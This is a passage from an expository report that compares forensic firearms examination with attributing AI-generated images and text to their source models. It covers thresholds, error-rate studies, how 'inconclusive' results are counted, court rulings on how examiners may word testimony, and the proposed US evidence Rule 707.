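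LineagePrint gives each set of images a score for how unfamiliar it looks compared with the registered generators. To find the threshold, the researchers draw a registered generator at random, take a set of its images, process them as the questioned images were processed, and calculate their score. They repeat this to get N reference scores and sort them from smallest to largest. The threshold is the score in position j:

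j = (N + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

Here α is the highest acceptable rate of false alarms. Suppose α is 5% and there are 99 reference sets. Then j is 100 × 0.95, or 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score. If the questioned set's score is higher, the program reports that its source is not on the register, which in the terms used for firearms is an elimination of every registered generator.

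If the questioned set came from a registered generator and was drawn in the same way as the reference sets, nothing distinguishes its score from the other 99, so it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It can exceed the threshold only if it ranks between 96 and 100, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

The method needs at least 19 reference sets to target a 5% false-alarm rate. With 20, the threshold is the highest reference score, which one unusual set can raise considerably. More sets make the threshold steadier, but even with 99 independent sets, the false-alarm rate of any one threshold will often be anywhere from about 2% to 9%, because the 5% limit applies to the average over many repetitions of the whole procedure.

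The 5% limit is also an average over the registered generators. If ten are registered, the program could wrongly eliminate one of them half the time, never wrongly eliminate the other nine, and still meet the limit. If a case concerns a single suspected generator, investigators should draw all their reference sets from that generator so that the limit applies to it.

The threshold limits false eliminations but not false identifications. At the 5% target, LineagePrint flagged 66% of the sets from 29 unregistered models as unfamiliar, which leaves about a third that an investigator could wrongly attribute to a registered generator. Models with a registered relative were the hardest to flag, and seven of these 17 were flagged in no more than 19% of their sets. A result below the threshold should therefore count as "not eliminated", and an identification needs a second test against other sources.

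Investigators could try to set the upper threshold in the same way, using 99 sets from other generators, but the guarantee would hold only if the true source were comparable to a random draw from those generators. A forger does not choose a model at random, and may use a closely related model that the investigators have never heard of.

### Comparable reference material

Even the limit on false eliminations no longer holds if the reference images were processed differently from the questioned ones. LineagePrint's false-alarm rate averaged 2% when Chen and colleagues processed both in the same way, but 35% when they left the reference images unprocessed. It was still 31% when they gave the reference images the most similar of the other kinds of processing.

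Firearms examiners take a similar precaution. OSAC's proposed standard advises them to test-fire ammunition of the same calibre, design and composition as the questioned bullet. It also requires them to compare the test fires with one another to see how consistently the gun marks bullets, and recommends doing this before they look at the questioned bullet. Investigators of an AI output can do the same by scoring reference samples against each other. If a chatbot's own letters often score below 30 against each other, a similarly low score for the forged letter is no reason to eliminate that chatbot.

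Investigators often do not know how a picture found online has been processed. Chen and colleagues could tell which of ten kinds of processing their test images had undergone by comparing average features. But they averaged over all the test sets for each kind, whereas an investigator may have only eight pictures. If the processing remains uncertain, investigators could repeat the comparison with several plausible kinds of processing and report an elimination only if every comparison supports it.

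### Elimination by class features

Examiners can eliminate some sources without a score. OSAC's proposed standard requires them to report an exclusion when they find that class characteristics disagree. There are a few comparable tests for AI outputs, and the best is timing. If a newspaper received the forged letter in March and nobody could use the suspected model until June, that model did not write it.

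The conclusion is only as reliable as the two dates. The forger chose the date typed at the top of the letter, so the newspaper's record of receiving it is much better evidence. The model's public release date may be too late, because developers and invited testers can often use a model earlier. The release date also eliminates only the version it belongs to. If a company built the June chatbot on a base model that had been available since January, the base model and other models built on it remain possible sources.

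Most other class features of AI outputs are less reliable, because a user can change them or work around them:

| Observation | Why it seems to eliminate the model | What could have happened instead |
|---|---|---|
| The letter mentions a recent event | The model's training data ended earlier | The user supplied the fact, or the model had a search tool |
| The letter is in a language the model writes badly | The model could not have produced fluent text | Another program translated or corrected it |
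| The image has an unusual size | The generator does not offer that size | Someone cropped or enlarged it |
| The image has no watermark | The service marks every image | Editing removed the mark, or someone ran a copy of the weights without it |

A barrel with four grooves can't leave six groove impressions, whatever the shooter does. The features in the table are a much weaker constraint because they describe only what a service normally produces. Investigators can treat a mismatch as grounds for elimination only after they have considered how the text or image could still have come from that service.

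Settings can also change features that seem to belong to the model itself, as Chen and colleagues found when they changed the size of SDXL's images. An investigator who has reference images at only the usual size could easily eliminate the true source, much as an examiner might after comparing different types of bullet fired from the same gun. Before eliminating a model, investigators should try the settings its users can change, and report no conclusion if they could not test the likely ones.

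### The choices that people still make

A program that applies two thresholds to a score can look entirely objective, but people have made at least four choices before it runs:

- **Candidates.** Someone decides which models are possible sources. In the invented example, adding 180 candidates reduced an 89% probability to 45%.
- **Reference samples.** Someone chooses the prompts, settings and processing. In LineagePrint's case, using unprocessed images raised false alarms from 2% to 35%.
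- **Features.** Someone decides what the program measures, such as fine texture or artistic style, and which shared marks it should ignore.
- **Thresholds.** Someone decides how many errors of each kind to accept, or borrows a number, as the designers of the cells method did.

Likelihood ratios still involve these choices. Two experts at NIST have warned that presenting evidence this way risks letting personal preference into expert testimony. The sibling example shows how that could happen, since an expert could correctly report either 160 or 4 for the same letter, depending on which alternative they considered.

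Still, it matters when people use their judgement. An examiner at a microscope judges each case separately, using a threshold that nobody else can inspect. The designers of a scoring program make most of their judgements once, before the case exists, so other people can inspect those choices, dispute them and test their effect on thousands of known samples. A bad threshold affects every case in the same way, and testing can reveal it. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues went further and wrote down which comparison would count as success before they generated the images.

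Each case still requires some judgement. Investigators cannot list the candidates for a forged letter until it appears, and they have to choose reference samples that match its subject, language and history. They can keep the result from influencing these decisions by recording them before the program scores the questioned item. Ideally, a colleague who does not know which model is suspected would choose the prompts.

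An investigator may be tempted to adjust the comparison after seeing the score. Suppose the letter scores 68, just short of an identification, and the investigator then notices that two of the reference letters seem untypical. Removing them raises the score to 72. There may be a good reason to remove them, but the investigator looked for one only because the score was disappointing. The rule has become a case-by-case judgement again, and the 0.5% rate of false identifications no longer applies, because nobody adjusted the references after seeing the score in the tests that produced that rate.

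## Measuring how often the conclusions are wrong

A rule fixed in advance can still give wrong answers. To find out how often, testers must have participants apply it to items whose source only the testers know. Firearms researchers call such a test a black-box study because it scores the examiners' answers and ignores how they reached them. These studies report low error rates, but researchers and examiners disagree about what the rates mean. The same disagreement would arise over any AI attribution program that can answer "no conclusion".

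### Two large studies of examiners

*Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022) describes the FBI/Ames study, a test that the FBI Laboratory ran. In the study, 173 volunteers from 41 US states made 8,640 comparisons, half of bullets and half of cartridge cases. Aggadi and colleagues later used the results to estimate likelihood ratios.

The organisers chose difficult material. Most of the pistols had barrels and slides made one after another, which makes subclass marks likely, and the ammunition was steel, which takes marks less readily than brass. Each set contained one questioned item and two test fires from a single pistol, all from the same make and model. Only about a third of the sets matched, so participants couldn't pick the best candidate, as they could in the ten-barrel test.

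| What the examiners compared | Identification | Inconclusive | Elimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullets from the same gun | 1,076 | 288 | 41 |
| Bullets from different guns | 20 | 1,861 | 961 |
| Cartridge cases from the same gun | 1,056 | 339 | 25 |
| Cartridge cases from different guns | 26 | 1,434 | 1,375 |

The researchers estimate false identification rates of 0.656% for bullets and 0.933% for cartridge cases. False eliminations were more common, at 2.87% and 1.87%. These estimates differ slightly from the results of simple division, such as 20/2,842, or 0.70%, because they come from a statistical model in which each examiner has their own error rate.

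Ten of the 173 examiners made all 20 false identifications of bullets, and three of those ten made 11 of them. One participant falsely identified four of 18 different-source bullet sets. The average error rate is therefore far too low for some examiners and probably too high for most. But the study can't show that any one examiner is reliable, because each compared only about 16 different-source bullet sets on average. An examiner with a true error rate of 17% would still have a one in twenty chance of making no mistakes on 16 sets.

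The participants worked without their laboratories' usual checks, so a second examiner might have caught some of these errors in casework. No set contained guns of different classes, yet participants reportedly based about a third of their eliminations on class characteristics. Scurich and Albright (2026) conclude in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* that either someone misdescribed the design or the participants were confused about what a class characteristic is.

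The Bullet Black Box Study was smaller, with 3,156 comparisons by 49 examiners, but it used a wider range of guns, ammunition and damage. All its false identifications involved bullets of the same class. A few participants again made many of the errors, with two making more than half of the false identifications and three making nearly half of the false exclusions. Most participants who made no errors also reached fewer correct conclusions than average, so they avoided mistakes partly by answering "inconclusive" more often.

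The results also depended heavily on the gun. Bullets from the Glock 17 pistols, which have polygonal rifling instead of conventional lands and grooves, produced far more inconclusive and unsuitable verdicts than bullets from the other guns. The Bullet Black Box Working Group therefore warns against quoting a single overall error rate. The same examiners would have scored better if the organisers had used more guns that mark bullets clearly.

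### How inconclusive answers change the error rate

Suppose examiners compare 100 pairs of bullets from different guns and report one identification, 49 eliminations and 50 inconclusives. The error rate is 1% if researchers count the inconclusives as correct, 2% if they exclude them, and 51% if they count them as errors.

| Treatment of inconclusives | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as answers, but not as errors | 1/100 | 1% |
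| Leave them out | 1/50 | 2% |
| Count them as errors | 51/100 | 51% |

If a suspect's gun didn't fire the bullet, the examiner has a 1% chance of wrongly linking the two and a 51% chance of failing to clear the gun. The 2% is the chance that a firm conclusion about such a pair is wrong.

The three methods give error rates of 0.7%, 2.0% and 66% for the different-source bullets in the FBI/Ames study. For bullets from the same gun, they give false elimination rates of 2.9%, 3.7% and 23%. The first method is easy to exploit, because an examiner who answered "inconclusive" every time would have an error rate of zero.

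A table with two rows for the truth and three columns for the conclusion lets readers calculate whichever rate they need, so there is no need to choose one for them. In its review of firearms testimony from a 1995 murder trial, the Texas Forensic Science Commission (2024) proposes such tables and considers error rates from black-box studies an unsuitable metric.

The full counts also show how much evidence an inconclusive answer carries. In the FBI/Ames study, examiners gave one for 65% of different-source bullet pairs and 20% of same-source pairs, so the answer was about three times as likely if the guns differed. The subdivisions of the scale are even more informative:

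| Answer for bullets | Same gun | Different guns |
|---|---|---|
| Inconclusive A, leaning towards identification | 9.0% | 9.4% |
| Inconclusive B, leaning neither way | 8.9% | 29.8% |
| Inconclusive C, leaning towards elimination | 2.6% | 26.2% |

Inconclusive A was about equally common whether or not the bullets came from the same gun, so it gives little or no support for a match, although it sounds like weak support. Inconclusive C was ten times as common when the bullets came from different guns, which makes it useful evidence for a defendant. Laboratories that report only "inconclusive" do not distinguish between these two results.

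Iowa State University's *Iowa State Researchers Blow Whistle on Forensic Science Method* describes a similar imbalance in comparisons of cartridge cases. Gary Wells, who co-wrote the study, accuses examiners of failing to report evidence that favours the defence.

### Whether "inconclusive" can be a wrong answer

*Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons* (Cuellar et al., 2024) reviewed 28 validation studies of firearms examination and found serious flaws in all of them. According to *Rifling Through the Evidence*, an Undark article on the dispute, the problems include the studies' design, their sample sizes and how well the samples represent casework. Many of the studies also counted inconclusive answers as correct. Maria Cuellar, a statistician, compares this to giving marks to a student who answers "inconclusive" in an exam. The criticism implies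 that nobody knows how often firearms examiners are wrong.

Examiners reply that "inconclusive" makes no claim about which gun fired the bullet, so it can't be false. The Bullet Black Box Working Group argues more carefully that when one examiner reports an identification and another an inconclusive result, they disagree about whether the marks are sufficient, and calling either answer correct or incorrect would oversimplify. A bullet that hit a wall may have almost no usable marks. "Inconclusive" is then the best possible answer, and an examiner who correctly identified the gun would only have been lucky.

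That defence is sound for a ruined bullet but much weaker for a clear one. An AFTE committee has accepted that some inconclusive results are inappropriate, but Scurich and Albright point out that it gave no criteria for recognising them.

Luby and Kadane (2025), in *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies*, suggest examining how much of the variation in inconclusives comes from the items and how much from the examiners, which doesn't require judging each answer. If nine of ten examiners find the same bullet inconclusive, the bullet is probably the reason, but if one examiner finds nine bullets inconclusive that everyone else resolves, the reason is probably the examiner. The approach works best when many people see the same items, but in the FBI/Ames study every set was different, and in the Bullet Black Box Study no more than four people saw any one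 set.

Scurich and Albright would rather ask examiners how confident they are in each judgement. The answers would show how well each examiner separates matching from non-matching pairs, whatever threshold that examiner uses. AI attribution programs already produce a score that researchers can use in this way. But investigators also need the error rates at the threshold they will apply, because a program can rank most pairs correctly and still have a badly placed threshold.

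### Tests that look like casework

In most studies, the examiners know they are being tested. The Houston Forensic Science Center has tried to avoid this since December 2015 by slipping mock cases into its examiners' ordinary work. Staff from a separate division fire the guns and package the evidence as the police would. To check the answers later, they often mark items with an ultraviolet pen, whose ink the examiners can't see.

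Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022), in *Blind testing in firearms*, report the results of the first 51 cases. The laboratory made no false identifications and no false eliminations, but 40.3% of its determinations were inconclusive. (This figure includes 29 determinations on fragments and other items unfit for comparison. Without them, it is 42.5%.)

| True answer | Comparisons | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
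| Same gun | 386 | 31% |
| Different guns | 143 | 74% |

Some of the evidence was deliberately poor, and the laboratory doesn't count a justified inconclusive as an error. Still, an innocent owner's gun would have been cleared in only about a quarter of these comparisons. There were no errors in the 143 different-source comparisons, but even if they had been independent, the true error rate could have been as high as about 2%. They weren't independent, since one case could supply many of them. Two examiners had to agree on each answer, so the results describe the laboratory's procedure rather than one examiner's skill.

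Examiners sometimes recognised the mock cases. Peter Stout, who heads the laboratory, told Undark that one examiner recognised a mock case by smell, because the gun seemed too old for a recent crime. Examiners who spotted a test won a gift card, and those who mistook a real case for a test had to pay Stout a dollar.

A 2025 analysis by Nicholas Scurich, Stout and others reportedly found that examiners were 43.5% more likely to answer "inconclusive" when they recognised a case as a test. If examiners are more cautious when they know they are being tested, ordinary black-box studies could underestimate false identifications in casework.

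That figure calls for caution because only three of the 11 examiners had recognised mock samples, and those samples may have been unusual in ways that also made them harder to compare. Todd Weller, a forensic scientist, objected that comparing national studies with tests in one laboratory was "comparing apples to oranges". In March 2026, the journal that published the analysis was investigating concerns about it.

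Casework figures support the analysis less than they first seem to, because real cases probably contain many more matching pairs than the studies do. In a survey by Scurich, Garrett and Thompson (2022), examiners reported inconclusive results in about 20% of their casework, whereas the rate for different-source pairs in studies can exceed 50%. But they reported eliminations in only 12% of casework, so most of their answers must have been identifications. If 80% of the pairs in the FBI/Ames study had matched, and its participants had kept the same rates for each type of pair, they would have reported about 30% inconclusives, which is much closer to the survey's figure.

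Knowing about a test can also make people less cautious. In 2023, Collaborative Testing Services, which supplies proficiency tests to crime laboratories, asked about 280 examiners to compare four questioned bullets with test fires from one gun. None of the four came from that gun, and one was easy to eliminate because it came from a different type of gun. For the other three, 19.2% of the answers were false identifications and about half were inconclusive. Excluding the inconclusive answers, the error rate is 37%.

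The AFTE committee asked some of the examiners who had made these mistakes to explain them. Some had assumed that at least one bullet must match. One thought that the laboratory no longer allowed inconclusive answers and chose the nearest firm conclusion instead. Others had treated a lack of clear disagreement as agreement. The test materials also varied. One laboratory bought two sets and found that only one was marked well enough for firm conclusions. Participants with different sets had in effect taken different tests, so Scurich and Albright question combining their answers into one rate.

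### The Rhode Island misidentification

In real cases, several people can agree on a wrong answer. In 2021, an examiner at the Rhode Island State Crime Laboratory linked 13 cartridge cases to a Glock pistol that police had submitted, and a second examiner verified the result, but the pistol had not fired any of them.

In April 2022, a national database centre issued a lead linking the same cartridge cases to another Glock, recovered by a different agency. The laboratory had already named a pistol, so there seemed little reason to follow up the lead. When the first examiner was unable to testify in 2024, the second, who had approved the original conclusion, examined the evidence again and reached the same conclusion. A third examiner, who had heard from the first that the case was an identification, verified the new result. The mistake was discovered only when the cartridge cases were correctly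 matched to the other Glock.

The commission that oversees the laboratory hired a consultant, Ronald Nichols, to find out what had gone wrong. In *Report of Findings* (2024), Nichols concludes that the examiners relied too much on one mark, the scratches left where the edge of the firing-pin hole scrapes the cartridge case. Some of the lines agreed, as often happens by chance in a dense set of scratches, but they formed no matching pattern. The breech-face marks differed so much that Nichols considers the difference one of class characteristics, which is enough for an elimination. The firing-pin impressions were also clearly different.

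The examiners had correctly concluded that one gun fired all 13 cartridge cases, so a single wrong comparison was enough to misattribute all of them. The laboratory was accredited, and its rules required blind verification. But its worksheet had space for both the examiner's and the verifier's results, which made it hard to keep the verifier from seeing the examiner's result. Nichols thinks the earlier conclusions probably influenced the later ones.

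Scurich argues in Scientific American that people who expect a match may unconsciously look for similarities and ignore mismatched class characteristics. Scurich and Albright describe some direct evidence that the first examiner's conclusion influences the verifier. In a European study of casework, the odds of disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner didn't know that conclusion. The study could not show which examiner was right, because nobody knew the true source.

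In the Bullet Black Box Study, the organisers knew the correct answers, and no two participants made the same false identification. The working group infers that blind verification would generally have caught those errors. Yet only 12% of the participants said their laboratories always required it.

### A test plan for AI attribution

The firearms studies suggest what a convincing test of an AI attribution program should include.

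| Lesson from firearms | Requirement for a test of AI attribution |
|---|---|
| The ten-barrel test always included the right gun | Use some items from models that are not on the candidate list |
| Examiners made false identifications between guns of the same class | Include siblings, such as other fine-tunes, sizes and versions of a suspected model |
| Damaged bullets and mixed ammunition changed the answers | Compress, crop, shorten or paraphrase items as real users would, including several changes in a row |
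| Results for one gun and ammunition may not hold for another | Test the current version of each model, and repeat the test after an update |
| A single rate can hide the inconclusives | Publish the counts of all three conclusions for same-source and different-source pairs |
| Overall rates depend on the mix of guns | Report results separately for each model, kind of processing, language and length |
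| Examiners may behave differently when they recognise a test | Slip items of known origin into real investigations |

Separate results matter because the overall rate of false identifications depends on how many of the different-source test letters siblings wrote. The invented program from the last section wrongly identifies 0.5% of letters from unrelated chatbots and 20% of letters from a sibling. If siblings wrote 5% of the test letters, its overall rate would be about 1.5%. If they wrote half, the rate would be about 10%. An investigator could not learn the 20% rate for siblings from either average.

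Blind samples are useful even when a program makes the comparison, because people still choose the candidates, collect the reference samples and decide whether an item is fit for comparison. They may take more care over a test they know about than over a routine letter. A colleague could add a letter from a known chatbot to the queue, with a plausible story about where it came from, and later check the final report. This would test the whole procedure, as Houston's mock cases do.

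Developers should also keep some test items secret from the people who build the program. Otherwise the builders can adjust the program until it does well on those items, and its score will overstate how well it handles new ones. The different-source items should include letters by people and photographs from real cameras, since some suspected AI output will turn out not to be AI-generated.

The test also has to be large. To show with 95% confidence that a program makes false identifications in no more than 0.5% of different-source comparisons, testers would need about 600 independent comparisons with no false identifications, and more if there were any. Six hundred letters from two chatbots would not be enough, because letters from the same model share features and are likely to cause the same errors.

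### How published benchmarks compare with the plan

Researchers did not design the published benchmarks as validation studies for courts, and it would be unfair to dismiss them for that. Several meet parts of the plan:

| Benchmark | Where it comes closest | Main weakness as a test for casework |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, images | Unregistered models, relatives and ten kinds of processing | Sets in the main ancestry test reuse images from only 400 prompts per model |
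| Livne and colleagues, images | Generators missing from the list, with separate results | One configuration per generator in the 25-generator collection |
| SpCon, images | Several edits in a row, and pictures sent through real apps | Averages over seven generators can hide a weak result |
| Sun and colleagues, text | Paraphrases, translations and changes of topic | Models from 2024, and a main test that always lists the true source |
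| Modarres and colleagues, text | Separate results by language, task and amount of editing | Eight models from eight families, so no siblings |
| Bitton and colleagues, text | Unlisted models and a separate "no agreement" result | Names only the family, so it doesn't test siblings |

Chen and colleagues come closest to the plan because they measured what happens when the true source is missing, when it is related to a registered model, and when the images have been processed. The text benchmarks provide much less evidence about sibling models, which could be the most dangerous source of false identifications. Żatuchin's collection has newer models than Sun and colleagues', but its answers date from early 2026 at the latest, and operators may have replaced the models since.

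A classifier's error rate can also match a firearms error rate without being comparable to it. Sun and colleagues' classifier was wrong about 2.9% of texts from five chatbots. If the mistakes were spread evenly, about 0.7% of each chatbot's texts would be attributed to each of the other four, which equals the simple rate of false identifications for bullets in the FBI/Ames study. But most of the bullet comparisons had no correct match to find, whereas the classifier could always choose the right chatbot. The researchers' test without Grok-2 showed how much the classifier depended on having that option.

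The classifier also had to name a source every time, while the examiners could answer "inconclusive" and did so for most of the different-source bullets. A fair comparison would give the classifier the same option and count all three outcomes.

None of these benchmarks is a blind test of an investigation. The researchers made or collected the samples and ran the programs themselves, so the results don't show how often an investigator would choose the wrong candidate models or unsuitable reference samples. For now, the published accuracies are good evidence that models leave usable traces, but they can't serve as error rates for attributing a forged letter or a doubtful photograph.

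### Errors that repeat

An examiner may misjudge a pair that nine others would get right, and may judge the same pair correctly another day. A second opinion can therefore help, provided that the second examiner doesn't know the first answer. If two examiners each made false identifications in 1% of comparisons, and their errors were independent, both would falsely identify the same pair only once in 10,000 comparisons. In practice the risk is higher, because both examiners can misjudge an unusually deceptive pair.

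Running a program a second time provides no such protection. A program with fixed weights and settings will normally give the same letter the same score each time, so it will repeat a false identification. Ten laboratories that use the program will all report the same wrong source, and a court could mistake their agreement for ten separate confirmations.

Different programs can make the same error. Bitton and colleagues' three classifiers, none of them trained on DeepSeek's writing, agreed on the same wrong model family for most of DeepSeek-R1's texts. Unlike the verifiers in Rhode Island, who knew the earlier answer, the classifiers had no answer to copy, but they shared the same gap in their training. An independent check needs a program with different training data and, if possible, a different kind of feature.

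An average error rate can badly understate the risk when a program makes the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose a program's training data included no texts from 100 particular models. It correctly rejects every text from 99 of them but attributes 75% of the texts from the last one to a listed chatbot. If researchers test it on equal numbers of texts from all 100, the error rate is only 0.75%. If the last model becomes popular and produces 40% of the forged letters from these models in casework, the same program's error rate on those letters rises to 30%.

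Researchers should therefore count how many models a program has been tested on, as well as how many texts. Suppose a program correctly rejected all 10,000 letters in a test, 1,000 from each of ten unlisted models. If the ten were a random sample, the program could still fail on up to about 26% of similar models, at the usual 95% confidence level. Testing more letters from the same ten models would make the results for those models more precise but would provide hardly any information about other models.

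But repeatable errors are easier to find and correct. Nichols could not reconstruct exactly how the Rhode Island examiners had reached their answer, and had to re-examine evidence from 15 cases by hand. Investigators who discover that a program confuses two models can reproduce the error, measure how often it occurs and search old reports for the wrongly named source. They can rerun those cases with a corrected program if they kept the questioned files, the reference samples and a record of the version they used. The corrected version needs a new test, because retraining a program to recognise one model can change its answers about others.

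## Reporting the result to a court

Investigators must word their conclusions about an AI output so that a judge or juror will not misunderstand them. Courts, mostly in the United States, have argued for years about how firearms examiners should word their conclusions, and attribution experts are likely to face the same objections.

### Limits on firearms testimony

The US Justice Department sets uniform language for its own examiners' testimony and reports. Examiners may report the usual three conclusions, but they may not claim that a gun fired a bullet to the exclusion of all other guns, or that their method never errs. In a statement quoted by AFTE, the department says the rules also restrict terms that might imply measurement or statistics, because examiners' conclusions are not measurements. An attribution program produces measurements, so its users should report the numbers and the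 tests that support them.

*Judging Firearms Evidence*, a review of more than 300 US rulings, found that over half date from 2009 or later, after scientists began to criticise firearms comparison publicly. Most judges who responded to the criticism still admitted the testimony but limited its wording. In 2019, for example, a judge in Washington, D.C. ruled that an examiner could say, at most, that a pistol "cannot be excluded" as the source of a cartridge case.

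Maryland's highest court set a similar limit in 2023. Police had found Kobina Abruquah's housemate murdered in their home, where two guns were hidden. An examiner eliminated one, a Glock pistol, and testified that the other, a Taurus revolver, had fired four bullets and a fragment from the scene. The trial judge had forbidden claims of "practical certainty" but allowed the examiner to report an identification.

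The court ruled, by four votes to three, that this was still too strong. Fader (2023), in *Kobina Ebo Abruquah v. State of Maryland*, wrote for the majority that the evidence showed examiners could reliably say whether marks were "consistent or inconsistent" with those from a particular gun, but not that they could reliably say, without qualification, that the gun had fired the bullets. This left an "analytical gap" between what the method could support and what the examiner had told the jury. The majority could not be sure that the testimony had not influenced the verdict, so it ordered a new trial.

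The ruling covers only the evidence the trial judge had seen. The majority declined to consider newer studies, including Houston's blind tests, and left them for another case.

The idea of an analytical gap applies to AI attribution. If tests have shown only that a program can recognise the SDXL family, an expert can't use its result to testify that SDXL itself made a picture, and certainly not that a particular customer made it.

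### The dispute over "consistent with"

AFTE objected that "consistent with" is vague. Suppose two bullets have the same class characteristics but too few individual marks for a conclusion. The examiner would report an inconclusive result, yet could truthfully testify that the bullets are "consistent with" having come from the same gun. A juror might take that testimony as evidence of a match, even though the finding was neutral. AFTE also pointed out that nobody had measured error rates for examiners who use this wording.

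Both objections are sound, and the first is at least as serious for AI. A picture could be "consistent with" a generator because it has that generator's own fingerprint, or because it came from another generator that uses the same decoder.

AFTE also disputed the court's reading of the error studies. Fader had written that the FBI/Ames researchers judged examiners' consistency against what was "in essence, random chance". AFTE replied that the researchers had calculated the expected agreement from each examiner's own answers. It cited an example by the statistician Max Morris, in which an examiner is right 95% of the time and makes independent errors. If there are only two possible answers, she will agree with herself in 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of repeated comparisons. That is the level expected by chance, even though she isn't guessing. The example is a fair reply to the court's wording,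 but it doesn't settle how much consistency a court should demand.

Milder wording may not change what jurors decide. Garrett, Scurich and Faigman tested the Maryland formula and found it ineffective, in their 2025 article *Ineffectiveness of the “Consistent with” Judicial Limitation on Forensic Firearm Identification Testimony*. Scurich and Faigman are prominent critics of firearms testimony, but the finding is awkward for critics too, because it suggests that a limit they might have welcomed does little to protect defendants.

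"Cannot be excluded" may work better. *Judging Firearms Evidence* cites a 2020 study of mock jurors in which that phrase did influence verdicts, perhaps because it reminds jurors that another gun could be the source. Maryland courts also accept it. Mealey's *Maryland Firearms Examiner's Testimony Is Admissible Under Abruquah, Court Says* (2025) reports that an appeals court approved testimony that a single unknown gun "could not be excluded" as the source of evidence from two crime scenes.

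Canadian courts have been more permissive. Sara Gordon, a law scholar at the University of British Columbia, argues that they have admitted firearms comparisons for nearly 100 years largely on examiners' own claims of reliability. According to the abstract published in Legal Theory Blog's *Gordon on Gatekeeping Forensic Firearms Evidence in Canada* (2026), examiners routinely testify in categorical terms without adequately explaining the method's limits. Gordon calls on judges to scrutinise the evidence before admitting it and to restrict examiners to conclusions that the research supports, and says existing Canadian law already allows this.

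### Reporting performance in comparable conditions

Researchers at NIST have proposed changing what accompanies the conclusion. They recommend that examiners report whether they followed an approved method, and how that method performed on test samples similar to the evidence in the case. Reed, in *Texas Forensic Science Commission Supports NIST Recommendations*, lists three questions that this information should help a court answer:

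1. Which method did the examiner use?
2. How well does it distinguish between the possibilities at issue, such as one gun or two?
3. How relevant are the test data to this particular examination?

A single error rate isn't enough to answer the third question. Suppose an attribution program, tested on images that the suspected generator did not make, gives one false identification in 900 clean files and nine in 100 screenshots. The overall rate is 1%, but a court considering a screenshot needs the 9% rate for screenshots.

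That figure is also less certain because it comes from only 100 images. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 16%. Investigators who keep narrowing the comparison to more similar samples will eventually have too few to measure anything, so they have to decide which differences matter and explain why.

Under the NIST proposal, an inconclusive opinion is appropriate if the examiner followed the method properly. This avoids arguments about whether "inconclusive" is right or wrong. But an examiner can follow a poor method perfectly, so the performance data are essential. The Texas Forensic Science Commission has set up a working group to put the proposal into practice. The commission's general counsel, Lynn Garcia, told Reed that one practitioner expected the first steps to be difficult.

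### When nobody testifies for the program

In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence already covers experts who use software. The side that calls an expert must show that the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, comes from reliable methods and applies those methods reliably to the case. It's less clear that the rule applies if, for example, a police officer simply runs an attribution program and hands the printout to the court.

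Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap. The version published for comment in August 2025 applied Rule 702's requirements to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert. Many commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. *Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026), an article on the University of Minnesota's law journals site, objects that judges would have to become experts on the reliability of training data.

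In May 2026, the committee that drafts the evidence rules rewrote the proposal to cover "artificial intelligence" instead. The new draft, which appears in the chair's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), keeps the four requirements and adds that meeting them "ordinarily requires the proponent to provide an expert". A judge could accept other proof only in exceptional circumstances, such as convincing validation tests with a low error rate. The other side would also have to receive reasonable notice.

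The committee's note lists what judges would usually consider. For an image attribution program, its points might translate as follows:

| What the judge would consider | What investigators could provide |
|---|---|
| Whether the training data suit the case | A list of the generators and kinds of processing in the data, including relatives of the suspected model |
| Whether tests resembled the case | Counts of all three outcomes for images of similar size and history |
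| Whether others can reproduce or audit the result | The program version, questioned file, reference images and scores |
| Whether outsiders have evaluated the program | Independent test results, and access for the opposing side |
| Whether the opponent knows how it works | The same explanation that a human expert would have to disclose |

The note advises judges to exclude a program's results in most cases if nobody can explain how it reaches them. An expert could overcome this by describing how developers trained the program and showing that it makes few errors. Most of the neural networks used for attribution would probably depend on this exception, so the lack of tests on sibling models, already a scientific problem, also makes it harder to get the networks' results admitted.

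The proposal is not law and may never be. According to the Proskauer law firm's timeline, the parent committee sent it back for further study in June 2026. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes a symposium planned for October on whether such rules are needed. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Even if they revive it, the rule could not take effect for more than three years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026).

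In a survey cited by Furman, only fifteen federal judges reported having dealt with even the simpler question of whether an item is a deepfake. Disputes over which model made an item are probably rarer still.

Attribution could still matter in a deepfake dispute. Under another draft, Rule 901(c), a party that calls a photograph an AI fake would first need enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The other side would then have to show that the photograph is more likely than not authentic. A match to a known generator might satisfy the first step, but it should not count as evidence of fabrication if it comes from a closed-set classifier whose list of possible sources includes no cameras.

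### How "inconclusive" becomes "did not match"

In March 2026, lawyers for Tyler Robinson, who is accused of killing the political activist Charlie Kirk, asked a court to delay a hearing. According to Snopes, they wrote that a federal agency "was unable to identify the bullet recovered at autopsy to the rifle". The result was inconclusive, but a Daily Mail headline, which Fox News criticised, said the bullet "did NOT match" the rifle. In July, International Business Times UK's *Charlie Kirk Case Update* (2026) still described the comparison as inconclusive.

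The lawyers' phrase made the mistake easy because "unable to identify" can describe either an inconclusive result or an elimination, in which the examiner concludes that the rifle did not fire the bullet. An elimination is much stronger evidence that the bullet came from a different gun. For bullets in the FBI/Ames study, an elimination was about twelve times as likely when the guns differed as when they were the same, while an inconclusive result was about three times as likely.

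*Judging Firearms Evidence* describes a case in which a laboratory reported "inconclusive" even though its examiners had reached a conclusion. The crime laboratory in Washington, D.C. had linked cartridge cases from two killings to one gun. Independent experts found that two guns were involved, and the laboratory's own examiners agreed when they looked again. After meeting with managers, however, the examiners reported the result as inconclusive. An audit found that the managers had acted to conceal the errors, and the laboratory lost its accreditation.

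### A model report

Suppose investigators want to know whether Alder 2, a fictional image generator, made the photograph of the flooded station. The first part of their report would be the same whatever the result.

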